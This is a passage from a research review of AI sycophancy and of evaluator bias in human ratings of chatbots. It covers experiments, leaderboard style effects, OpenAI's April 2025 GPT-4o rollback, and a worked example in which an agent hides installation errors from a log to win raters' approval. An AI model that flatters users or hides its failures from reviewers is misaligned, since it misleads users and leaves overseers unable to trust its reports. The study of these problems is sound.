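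Some people seem to know that they are choosing comfort. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), most participants who could choose between styles of AI response preferred the sycophantic one. They chose it because it made them feel understood, and they did not think it gave better advice. This suggests that evaluators might rate more accurately if a form asked separately about the quality of the advice and how supported they felt. But when Cheng and colleagues asked specifically about quality, agreement raised that rating too. Overall impressions similarly influenced the factual judgments of Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers.

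Telling a language model to be sycophantic doesn't always change what its users believe. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) describes randomized trials in the UK in which researchers told models to use sycophantic or persuasive techniques. Participants' beliefs were no different from those of people who had used the same kind of model without such instructions. These trials measured belief in political misinformation, while Rathje and colleagues measured attitudes, which may be easier to change. The UK result doesn't show how much participants liked the sycophancy.

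### A chatbot that was more agreeable and less popular

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people slightly preferred the less sycophantic of two chatbots. They recruited 1,510 US adults through Prolific, aiming to match the adult population's mix of gender, race and age. The 30 decision tasks, most with real money at stake, included dividing money with a stranger, choosing how much to invest, estimating a tax bill and saying how much one would pay for two bags of coffee.

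Each person did ten of the tasks. They first said which way they were leaning. In most tasks they then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before making a final decision. The baseline chatbot's prompt imitated the style of consumer products. The other chatbot had the same prompt plus an instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Everyone used both versions on different tasks, without knowing which was which.

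Both chatbots were sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations the baseline chatbot raised supported the person's initial leaning, compared with 77% for the chatbot with the added instruction.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot's usefulness and their enjoyment from 1 to 5. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation, and the researchers acted on one of these choices for a random 1% of participants.

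| Measure | Average | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of the newer model (GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wants the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

The effects of extra sycophancy are small, and the drop in demand is not significant at the usual 5% level (p < 0.10). But the estimates are precise enough to rule out any practically meaningful preference for more sycophancy. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to −0.03 for usefulness, and from a fall of 3 percentage points to roughly no change for demand. These data are inconsistent with a rise close to the 13% in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

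On tasks with a correct answer, people who talked to the baseline chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people who had no conversation. The more sycophantic chatbot appears to have helped less, although this difference was not significant in every analysis. It made people more certain of their decisions, but they rated it slightly less useful than the baseline. A held-out panel that gave these ratings would have ranked the two chatbots correctly.

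Conlon and Schwardmann also found that talking to an agreeable chatbot need not push people further toward what they already favor. Compared with no conversation, the baseline chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. In a separate survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted the reverse. The chatbot probably had this effect because, while mostly supportive, it still mentioned considerations that people had overlooked. If so, people who rate such a chatbot highly may be responding to useful advice, and its agreeable manner doesn't prove they are mistaken.

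The experiment didn't include a critical chatbot, so it didn't test whether people would have preferred one. Conlon and Schwardmann say their result does not mean users dislike sycophancy as such. They suggest that existing models may already provide about as much validation as people want.

### What could reconcile the findings

The experiments differ in what people were judging and in what the agreeable answer was up against:

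| Study | Subject | Agreeable version | Alternative | Participants' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Their own or an imagined conflict | Supports their conduct | Condemns it | Agreeable version |
| Rathje and colleagues | Their own political beliefs | Validates them | Challenges them | Agreeable version |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Their own decisions | Told to build their confidence | Ordinary agreeable chatbot | Alternative, slightly |
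| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Somebody else's question | More agreeable answer | Less agreeable answer | About even |

Much of the conflict between findings could come from what each study compared agreeable answers with. People may prefer mild agreement to both criticism and heavy flattery. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Their participants did not compare either chatbot with a tactful one that pointed out both sides.

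A preference of this shape can hide a shared error. In an invented example, let a be the agreeableness of an answer, and let its true quality be −(a − 2)², so that 2 is the best level. Evaluators judge quality correctly but add 2 points for each step of agreeableness:

| Agreeableness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Evaluators' score | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

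These evaluators prefer level 3 to both level 1, as Cheng's participants might, and level 4, as Conlon and Schwardmann's might. They would catch an extremely sycophantic model. But training on their ratings would produce a level 3 model, which new evaluators with the same taste would rate above level 2 even though its quality is lower. Conlon and Schwardmann's result is therefore good evidence against the idea that people want ever more flattery, but weaker evidence that current models are at the right level.

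Stakes may also affect whether people prefer agreeable answers. Someone offered a bonus for accurately estimating a tax bill loses money if the chatbot omits a good counterargument, so they have a reason to prefer accuracy. Someone who has quarreled with a friend may mainly want to keep a good opinion of themselves, and some of the harm from bad advice falls on the friend. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects on matters close to a person's identity. Their tasks included moral choices, such as how much to give to a stranger, but their main comparison combines ratings from all 30 tasks, so it can't show whether the preference for agreeable answers varies by subject.

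The results may also differ because Conlon and Schwardmann's participants used each chatbot several times, while Cheng's used only one and had nothing to compare it with. This can't be the whole explanation, since participants in Rathje's and Ibrahim's studies still chose the sycophantic version when given a choice.

The added instruction in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment made the chatbot more flattering and more inclined to agree, and also reduced its share of opposing arguments. Rathje and colleagues found that people enjoy validation, so participants may have liked the warmer treatment but disliked losing the opposing arguments slightly more, which would produce a small negative result overall. If so, a model that added only praise and kept its counterarguments could still get higher ratings.

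### What researchers count as sycophancy

These disagreements are harder to settle because researchers use "sycophancy" for different behaviors. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on AI sycophancy and distinguished responses to the user's position (a claim or an opinion) from responses to the user as a person (their abilities or feelings). They also distinguished open sycophancy, such as direct praise, from indirect sycophancy, such as leaving out a criticism.

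Of the 70 papers, 44 covered open agreement with a checkable claim. Only 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities or character, and only one covered indirect praise, such as lowering the standard for the user's work. Some papers covered more than one behavior. Evidence that people notice one of these behaviors does not show that they notice the others.

Two benchmarks give opposite results for Google's Gemini models. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested in SycEval, which measures whether a model abandons an answer when the user objects. It was the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which measures validation and indirectness in personal advice. Both results can be right, because a model can keep to its factual answers and still be too agreeable when giving advice, or the reverse. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported changes designed to reduce sycophancy, but ELEPHANT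 results still show substantial sycophancy in advice.

Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts in sycophancy and related fields. About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. They broadly counted flattery, unwarranted praise, and selective framing in favor of a user's position as sycophancy, but were divided over softened feedback and avoided criticism. Held-out evaluators told to "penalize sycophancy" would probably be divided over the same behaviors, and a model could gain approval through tactful omissions that many of them regard as good manners.

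According to Ye and colleagues, Rehani and others found that people perceive three distinct elements in sycophantic answers (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement) and dislike some more than others. If approval of a gushing model drops, people may therefore be objecting to its manner and not to its uncritical agreement.

### Which rater pools the evidence covers

The evidence that different rater pools share a preference for agreeable answers comes mainly from Americans. Cheng's experiments and Conlon and Schwardmann's used US participants, as did a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, whose sample matched the US census. Cheng and colleagues warn that their results probably reflect American social norms. They cite earlier work showing that expectations of humanlike AI vary between cultures, which could affect how people respond when it agrees with them. The UK trials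 add evidence from a second country, but only about beliefs.

Within the US, the samples are fairly broad in age, gender and race, but less typical in other ways. In Conlon and Schwardmann's sample, 59% had a four-year college degree, compared with 34% of US adults. For the live chat, Cheng and colleagues turned away about half of the people they recruited, mostly because those people could not recall a conflict like the examples. They also limited the chats to relatively minor disputes.

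People's experience with AI affects how highly they rate conversations with it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants who used AI tools at least weekly rated the conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful and 0.49 more enjoyable than the other participants did. That gap is far larger than the one between the two chatbots, so comparing scores from panels with different experience could easily mislead a developer.

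Less is known about professional groups. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Conlon and Schwardmann set out to compare occupations, so we can't tell from their results whether mediators, therapists or financial advisers also prefer agreeable answers. Their training might help them recognize one-sided advice. But they might judge a stranger's conversation strictly and still welcome agreement in a dispute of their own.

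The clearest disagreement in this evidence is between Cheng's participants and Conlon and Schwardmann's, who had opposite preferences despite coming from the same country and recruitment platform. Differences between rater pools are unlikely to explain that. The subject of the conversation, the person's stake in it and the alternative on offer are more promising explanations, and a developer can change all of them without changing the pool.

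## Records from deployed systems and public comparisons

Experiments can show what makes people prefer an agreeable answer, but not how much that preference matters when millions of people use a product for their own purposes. Companies that run chatbots and rating sites have records of this use. They seldom know which answers were right, but they can see how users' approval changes when a model changes.

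### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI said in the first of its two public accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it explained that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no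 test that isolates the effect of the clicks.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

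The users in the trial came from the same rater pool as the people whose clicks supplied the new reward signal, and they shared the bias that had helped shape the update. Some expert testers apparently did not fully share it. The offline evaluations failed because none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

The testers' warning may look more reliable in hindsight than it was. OpenAI has not said how often its testers feel that something is slightly off about an update that turns out to be fine. If that happens with most updates, ignoring the warning was more reasonable than it now looks.

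Ordinary users also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. People from the same rater pool can evidently approve of a model in a trial and object to it within days of a full release, perhaps because far more of them are using it, or because they can describe problems in words instead of only clicking a thumbs-up button.

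OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release approval process and said it would block a release over problems with a model's behavior even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, plan an optional early-testing phase for some releases, and give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback. Most of these measures add a different kind of evidence instead of making user trials larger.

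### Length, formatting and tone on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and is now called Arena, turns its visitors' votes into a ranking with the same formula that reward models use, except that each model has a strength in place of each answer's score. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group behind the site added the style of the answers to this formula. With length as the only style feature, it becomes

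P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γz)

where z is a normalized version of

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and γ is the effect of length on votes. Dividing by the total makes the difference between 20 and 40 words count for more than the difference between 500 and 520. Fitting the formula to the votes gives each model a strength with the effect of length removed. LMSYS treated headers, bold text and lists in the same way.

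Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold text. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is one unit longer on the normalized scale should win about 56% of the time. That is a modest advantage, but it moved several models a long way because many had similar scores:

| Model | Rank from votes | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
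|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The leading model stayed in first place, so style did not fully determine the rankings. But three models that had tied for sixth ended up 14 places apart.

These results show that votes are associated with style, but they don't establish that voters are wrong to reward it. A longer answer may contain a useful explanation, and LMSYS warned that its analysis does not account for a link between length and quality. If longer answers are often better, adjusting for length removes some real quality along with the bias.

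Arena later extended the method to tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), it had a language model classify the tone of each chatbot's answers and also counted emojis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. When Arena controlled for tone, emojis and formatting together, Grok-3 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

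The method works only for biases that somebody has thought to measure, and the list of known biases keeps growing. In 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats in which it had inserted a comparison. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a correction for each bias. Style effects can also vary in size by task. Arena turned off style control by default for its search leaderboard in August 2025 after noticing that style affected those votes differently.

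### Models tuned or selected for the voters

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and entered a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on LMArena, where it did well. The version the public could download was different. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized" for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, in which the model consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025).

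LMArena also added the downloadable version. A social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place on April 11. Meta said it had optimized the experimental version for conversation. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* explains that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized models and that this version had "Experimental" in its name. LMArena tightened its rules afterwards.

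The gap between the two versions gives a rough idea of how much a developer can gain with held-out voters by training for what people like. The experimental version also fell in the ranking when Arena controlled for tone and style, which suggests that they accounted for part of its success. However, nobody compared the accuracy of the two versions' answers, and the experimental one may really have been better at conversation.

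A developer can also optimize for voters' preferences without any training, by entering several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that one company tested 27 private versions. Arena disputed some of the paper's claims. If 27 versions were equally good, the top scorer would, on average, score about two standard errors above its true level. Collecting new votes would remove that advantage, but would not remove an advantage that came from a taste all voters share.

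Arena's current rules deal mainly with lucky scores and with companies releasing a different model from the one tested. Under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several private versions, but a score from private testing remains preliminary until enough new votes come in after the release. A company that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena also gives developers data from conversations with their unreleased models to help them improve the models.

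In October 2026, Arena used 5 million votes and explicit scoring criteria to train the image generator FLUX.2-dev, then entered it in its own ranking, where it rose to second place among text-to-image models. The training raters and the held-out evaluators therefore came from the same pool, which matters less for images than it would for medical advice.

Arena also ranks models without collecting new votes. According to its *Product Changelog*, a service launched in July 2026 does this with reward models built from millions of users' preferences. These rankings can repeat the voters' shared errors and add reward-model errors that new voters would have caught.

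### Checking the votes against facts

In July 2026 Arena introduced a reference measure for one aspect of quality, factual accuracy. Its system extracts factual claims from the answers in a random sample of comparisons, and AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena calibrated these estimates against claims that had already been checked. By the launch, Arena had labeled over 2 million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. In ordinary text conversations, 87% of the claims were true.

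In each comparison, the answer whose claims are more likely to be true on average wins on factuality. An answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false. A model could therefore do well on factuality by saying nothing of substance, so Arena combines factuality with the votes, with a default weight of 25% on factuality.

Across models, factuality had only a weak positive correlation with voters' preferences. Most of the models voters liked best scored lower as factuality counted for more. Voters also preferred newer models from nearly every company, but only OpenAI's had steadily become more factual over the same period. Google's and Anthropic's models had stayed at similar levels of factuality for the past year.

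This is the closest match in public records to the pattern that the shared-bias argument predicts, in which approval rises but an independent measure of quality does not. It is far from proof that the voters were wrong, because newer models may have improved at writing, programming or following instructions, which this measure doesn't cover. The AI fact-checkers also make mistakes, though probably different ones from a hurried visitor's. Still, the results show that a model's rise in the votes is poor evidence that its factual claims have become more reliable.

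### Prolific's comparison of 51 models

The most detailed evidence that people reward good answers comes from Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*. Prolific, the crowd-work platform that supplied participants for several of the experiments described earlier, sells access to raters, so it has a commercial interest in showing that their judgments are valuable. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because Prolific does not release the conversations, partly to stop developers from training on them.

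In the study, each person talks to two unnamed models about whatever matters to them. They compare the models on task performance, communication style, the flow of the conversation, and trust and ethics, and then choose an overall winner. The run that ended in June 2026 covered 51 models and 23,707 people in the UK and the US, who cast 50,769 decisive votes. Language models scored features of the conversations, such as how well an answer achieved the person's goal and how sycophantic it was.

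Prolific calls a win "taste" if the more effective answer won without relying on length or flattery, and "cheap" if the less effective answer won and was wordier or more flattering. There were 2.49 taste wins for every cheap one (95% confidence interval 2.39 to 2.60), but most votes fit neither category. The next table gives each feature's odds ratio, the factor by which an answer's odds of winning change when it has one standard deviation more of that feature than its rival.

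| Feature | All votes together | Model strength controlled | Chance of winning against an equally strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the person's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

In Prolific's comparisons, people did not prefer longer answers. They complained about "walls of text" but often still chose a thorough answer, apparently for its content. This differs from Arena's 2024 result, where length was the strongest style effect. Arena measured answer length, while Prolific used an AI's assessment of verbosity and scored effectiveness separately. The models Prolific tested were also about two years newer, and their developers may have made answers longer than people like.

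Sycophancy helped an answer win, even though it had almost no correlation (0.04) with achieving the person's goal. Confidence also helped, since the answer that expressed its uncertainty more appropriately was slightly less likely to win (odds ratio 0.91). Both effects are small, but they match the two weaknesses found in controlled experiments.

Controlling for model strength tests whether a model wins more often when it is more sycophantic than usual. With this control, the sycophancy effect drops from 1.33 to 1.12, which suggests that the models people preferred overall also scored higher for sycophancy. Prolific attributes about 60% of the original effect to differences between models, but explains that weak models happen to be sycophantic. If that were so, the estimate should have risen after the control, because weak models lose more often. Noise in the AI-assigned scores could also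 have contributed to the drop, because it weakens an estimate more once the differences between models are removed. The real effect could be somewhat larger than 1.12.

The main limitation is that Prolific had no answer key. A language model judged whether an answer achieved the person's goal, and a convincing but wrong answer could fool both the model and the voter. The 2.5-to-1 ratio is good evidence that people do not simply reward padding and praise, but weaker evidence that they can tell whether an answer is correct.

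### How much the choice of people matters

Prolific also tried to predict people's choices from the conversations. Its best methods were correct about 66% of the time, and they were just as accurate for people whose votes were not used to build them. What the methods learned about one group's taste therefore also applied to new people. This is useful for training a reward model, but it also means that a model that has learned to exploit one group's taste is likely to have similar success with the next group.

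A single factor accounted for 65% of the variation in people's ratings, so the four ratings mostly reflected an overall impression of which model was better. Prolific suggests that this explains why its predictions were correct no more than 66% of the time. The similarity between the two figures may well be a coincidence, since one measures variation and the other measures accuracy, and random guessing would already predict half of the choices.

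People differed in how they reached a decision. In about 42% of votes, nearly every rating favored the overall winner. In 41%, one or two ratings decided the vote and the rest were ties. In 17%, the person chose a model despite rating it worse on something. Each person tended to decide the same way across topics and models.

Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the variation in people's judgments. Demographics could still change a model's rank because many mid-ranked models had nearly equal scores. Several DeepSeek and Qwen models ranked three or four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three or four places higher in the UK.

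Developers are therefore unlikely to avoid a shared bias by recruiting evaluators from the same two countries who differ in age or education. Prolific is now testing whether psychological traits predict people's judging styles better than demographics do, but it does not expect these traits to improve its predictions of which model wins.

### A drift that a ranking cannot show

When Prolific removed the effects of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence from its ranking, the order hardly changed. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.99, although a few models moved several places, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell from fifth to tenth. Sycophancy could still matter, because a ranking shows only differences between models and would not reveal an effect common to all of them.

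If two models become more sycophantic by the same amount, the bonus that voters give for sycophancy cancels out, and each model's chance of beating the other stays the same. If every developer trains on similar preferences, all the models could become more sycophantic without changing rank.

Keeping an old model in the comparison doesn't solve the problem, because newer models would beat it more often and their developers would probably take that as progress. With Prolific's odds ratio of 1.12, a new model that differed only in being one standard deviation more sycophantic would beat the old one about 53% of the time. Detecting the drift requires measuring sycophancy itself across models released at different times.

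Prolific found no overall trend in sycophancy across successive model releases. The correlation between release order and sycophancy was about 0.01. Some developers had made their models less sycophantic, and one company's flagship went from among the most sycophantic to roughly neutral in a single generation. Training on human preferences evidently doesn't have to make models more sycophantic, at least when developers are watching for it.

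In a smaller change, the gap between taste wins and cheap wins narrowed from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026. Prolific thinks this happened because the models have become closer in quality, so style decides more contests. If so, held-out votes will become less informative about quality as the best models converge, even if neither the models nor the voters become more biased.

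### Ratings of conversations that may mislead the user

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude might have left users less in control of their own beliefs or decisions. They looked for conversations that could lead a user to believe something false, to adopt Claude's moral judgment in place of their own, or to take a personal step that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a partner a message that Claude had written.

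Claude Opus 4.5 classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe risks were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. When a conversation risked creating false beliefs, the chatbot had usually validated what the user already thought rather than inventing something new.

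The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average for all rated conversations, across all three risks and in every subject area.

In some conversations, there were signs that the harm had actually occurred. The ratings then depended on the kind of harm:

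| What the conversation showed | Thumbs-up rate compared with average |
|---|---|
| Risk of any of the three harms | Higher |
| User had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| User had acted against their own values | Much lower |
| User had adopted a moral judgment that wasn't their own | Much lower |

People who had sent a message drafted by the chatbot sometimes came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. A user who remains convinced has no reason to regret the advice, so waiting for the outcome does not always make a rating more reliable.

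The low ratings are less informative than they look because the researchers often identified harmful actions and judgments by the user's expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to click thumbs-down. The high ratings from people with false beliefs don't have this problem. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The classifier is also imprecise. In validation tests, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels.

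Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would encourage such replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite them, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers to select among them. Choosing the best from a larger set of replies barely changed the share of risky ones. The reward model therefore neither reproduced the preference in users' clicks nor corrected the behavior. Because the prompts were artificial and the AI grader was noisy, the result is weak evidence of how often the behavior occurs in normal use.

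### Who chooses to rate

Records of deployed systems contain the reactions of people with real questions, in numbers no experiment can match, so they can reveal rare or small effects. Their main weakness, besides the lack of correct answers to check against, is that most users never rate anything. By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 700 million conversations but only 82 million votes, or roughly one for every eight or nine conversations.

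Selective rating can change an approval figure even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with a chatbot. Satisfied users click thumbs-up 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 3% of the time, so 44% of clicks are positive. Now suppose a warmer version satisfies the same 70% of users but makes them twice as likely to click. The positive share rises to 61%, and a developer who sees only the clicks would think many more people were satisfied.

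Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. In the feedback that Sharma and colleagues studied, conversations with a moderate or severe risk became more common during 2025. The increase may have come from changes in the models, from users confiding more, or from a change in who leaves feedback. For instance, as models make fewer simple mistakes, people may have less reason to rate ordinary tasks, so personal conversations would make up more of the ratings.

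Prolific avoids part of this problem by asking participants for a verdict, but they know they are in a study. They also judge the conversation when it ends, usually before they could have acted on any advice.

Independent researchers have few ways to check these findings. As Anthropic acknowledges, they can use the companies' analyses, which often address the companies' own questions, or public datasets, which overrepresent casual use. Anthropic has run a pilot program in which three outside institutions designed and carried out their own studies of Claude conversations.

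## Evaluators who know more or see the outcome

Developers who have no record of which answers were right can look for evaluators who can find out. New evaluators' errors will still correlate with those of the training raters unless the new evaluators can see something that the training raters could not. People who can't check an answer have to judge it by features that usually go with quality, such as a confident tone or precise figures, and being able to check it reduces that need.

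Suppose an evaluator guesses an answer's quality from its manner, and such guesses miss the true quality with a variance of 1. The evaluator then checks the answer, and the check has an independent error with variance v. The best estimate combines the two:

estimate = (v × guess from manner + result of the check) / (1 + v)

If training makes answers sound one point better without improving them, the evaluator's estimate rises by v/(1 + v) points. An evaluator with no real way to check the answers has a very large v and adds almost the full point. One whose check is as reliable as the first guess (v = 1) adds half a point, and one with a perfect check (v = 0) adds nothing. Expertise, knowledge of the outcome and help from an AI assistant can all reduce v.

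### A hidden error message

*When Your AIs Deceive You* gives a worked example of raters who see too little. An AI agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs use the graphics card for computation. The raters see only a log, and the agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of it, so a failed installation doesn't show up there.

| What happened after the driver installation | True value | What the log says about CUDA |
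|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | Success |
| Agent stopped without trying | 1 | Nothing |
| Installation failed, error visible | −4 | Error |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −4 − r | Nothing |

Here r is an extra penalty for hiding the failure. A rater who sees no mention of CUDA believes with probability p that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise that it never tried. The rater therefore values the silent log at

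(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4 − r) = 1 − p(5 + r)

A visible failure is worth −4, so hiding it improves the rating whenever p < 5/(5 + r). With r = 5, the threshold is 0.5. A fairly trusting rater with p = 0.2 values the silent log at −1, although a hidden failure is really worth −9. Training on such ratings teaches the agent to hide errors, and held-out evaluators who read the same logs with the same trust will approve. But an evaluator who tries to run a program that needs CUDA will find the problem at once.

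Making raters more suspicious can cause a different failure, which the researchers call overjustification. Suppose the installation works only 20% of the time. Trying it openly is then worth −1 on average, so the agent should stop after the driver. But a rater with p = 0.7 values a silent log at −6, because an honest stop looks like a hidden failure. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt the installation just to show that it is hiding nothing.

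A developer who knew exactly what raters infer from each log could correct for those inferences. This correction produced the best behavior in three of four small simulated tests. It can still fail when different events leave identical logs. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons can reveal how much raters would value each case.

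### Professional translators and crowd workers

Experts may see significance in visible details that mean nothing to other people. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-evaluate entries from WMT 2020, a machine translation competition. The translation systems are now old, but few studies compare experts and crowd workers so thoroughly on the same material.

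In the Chinese–English part, the competition's crowd workers had compared each translation with an English reference translation. The professionals worked from the Chinese documents and marked every error, up to five per segment. The penalty was usually 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, and 25 for a completely garbled segment. Freitag and colleagues also asked new crowd workers and a separate group of professionals to score the translations on the same 7-point scale. The table shows the resulting ranks for half of the ten entries.

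| Entry | Competition's crowd workers | New crowd workers, 7-point scale | Professionals, 7-point scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation A | not ranked | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human translation B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The competition's crowd workers put a professional human translation last of the nine entries they ranked, while professionals put it second of ten. Across all the entries, the competition's ranking correlated negatively with the ranking based on marked errors.

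The 7-point scale gives the fairest comparison of the two groups because both used the same form. The crowd workers' averages all lay between 4.83 and 5.11, so tiny differences decided the ranking. The professionals clearly separated the human translations from the machine translations. Some of the disorder in the crowd's ranking was probably noise, since each segment had one crowd rating but three professional ones.

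One English–German entry, a human translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could, seems to have consistently misled the new crowd workers. They ranked it behind two machine systems, while professionals ranked it above every machine system. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to compare with the original. A system trained on such ratings would probably learn to translate too literally, and a new crowd panel would rate its translations highly.

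The competition's own raters, a mix of researchers and translators, had ranked the reworded translation last, so some experience of translation was evidently not enough to prevent this mistake. Asking raters to mark errors may have helped because they then had to point to a specific fault, which a free but accurate translation doesn't have.

There was no answer key, so the professionals' ranking could be wrong. The two groups of professionals largely agreed on the ranking of systems, but shared professional tastes could explain that. They agreed much less on individual segments. Of the six who marked errors in Chinese–English translations, the strictest gave almost 80% more error points than the most lenient. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking would need about 950 professional ratings per system for English–German and 3,700 for Chinese–English.

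A developer can reduce the cost by asking experts to re-judge a random sample of answers:

corrected score = crowd's average over all answers − average of (crowd score − expert score) over the sample

If the differences between crowd and expert scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, a sample of 400 answers gives the correction a standard error of 0.025. The sample has to come from the model under test, because a correction based on the previous model would miss any change in how easily answers fool the crowd.

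### Medical advice and emotional support

Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed factual errors that the researchers found, especially in assertive answers. Other studies have looked for the same gap on questions where a wrong answer could hurt someone. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions and doctors' replies from a health website and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. In one experiment, 96 members of the public rated a selection of answers without knowing their source.

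| Source of the answer | Called valid | Trust (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Lay readers rated the low-accuracy answers only slightly below the high-accuracy ones, and about as highly as the doctors' replies. They found the doctors' replies harder to understand, which may have lowered the ratings of those replies. An evaluation by lay readers would have missed most of the difference the physicians saw.

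The physicians were biased too, against answers they knew came from AI. Three of them also rated the doctors' replies, knowing which answers were AI-generated, and scored the AI answers as significantly less accurate. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference. The physicians who supplied the accuracy labels apparently knew they were judging AI answers, so some of the low-accuracy answers may have been more accurate than their labels suggest. An answer could also get a low-accuracy label if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said it was accurate.

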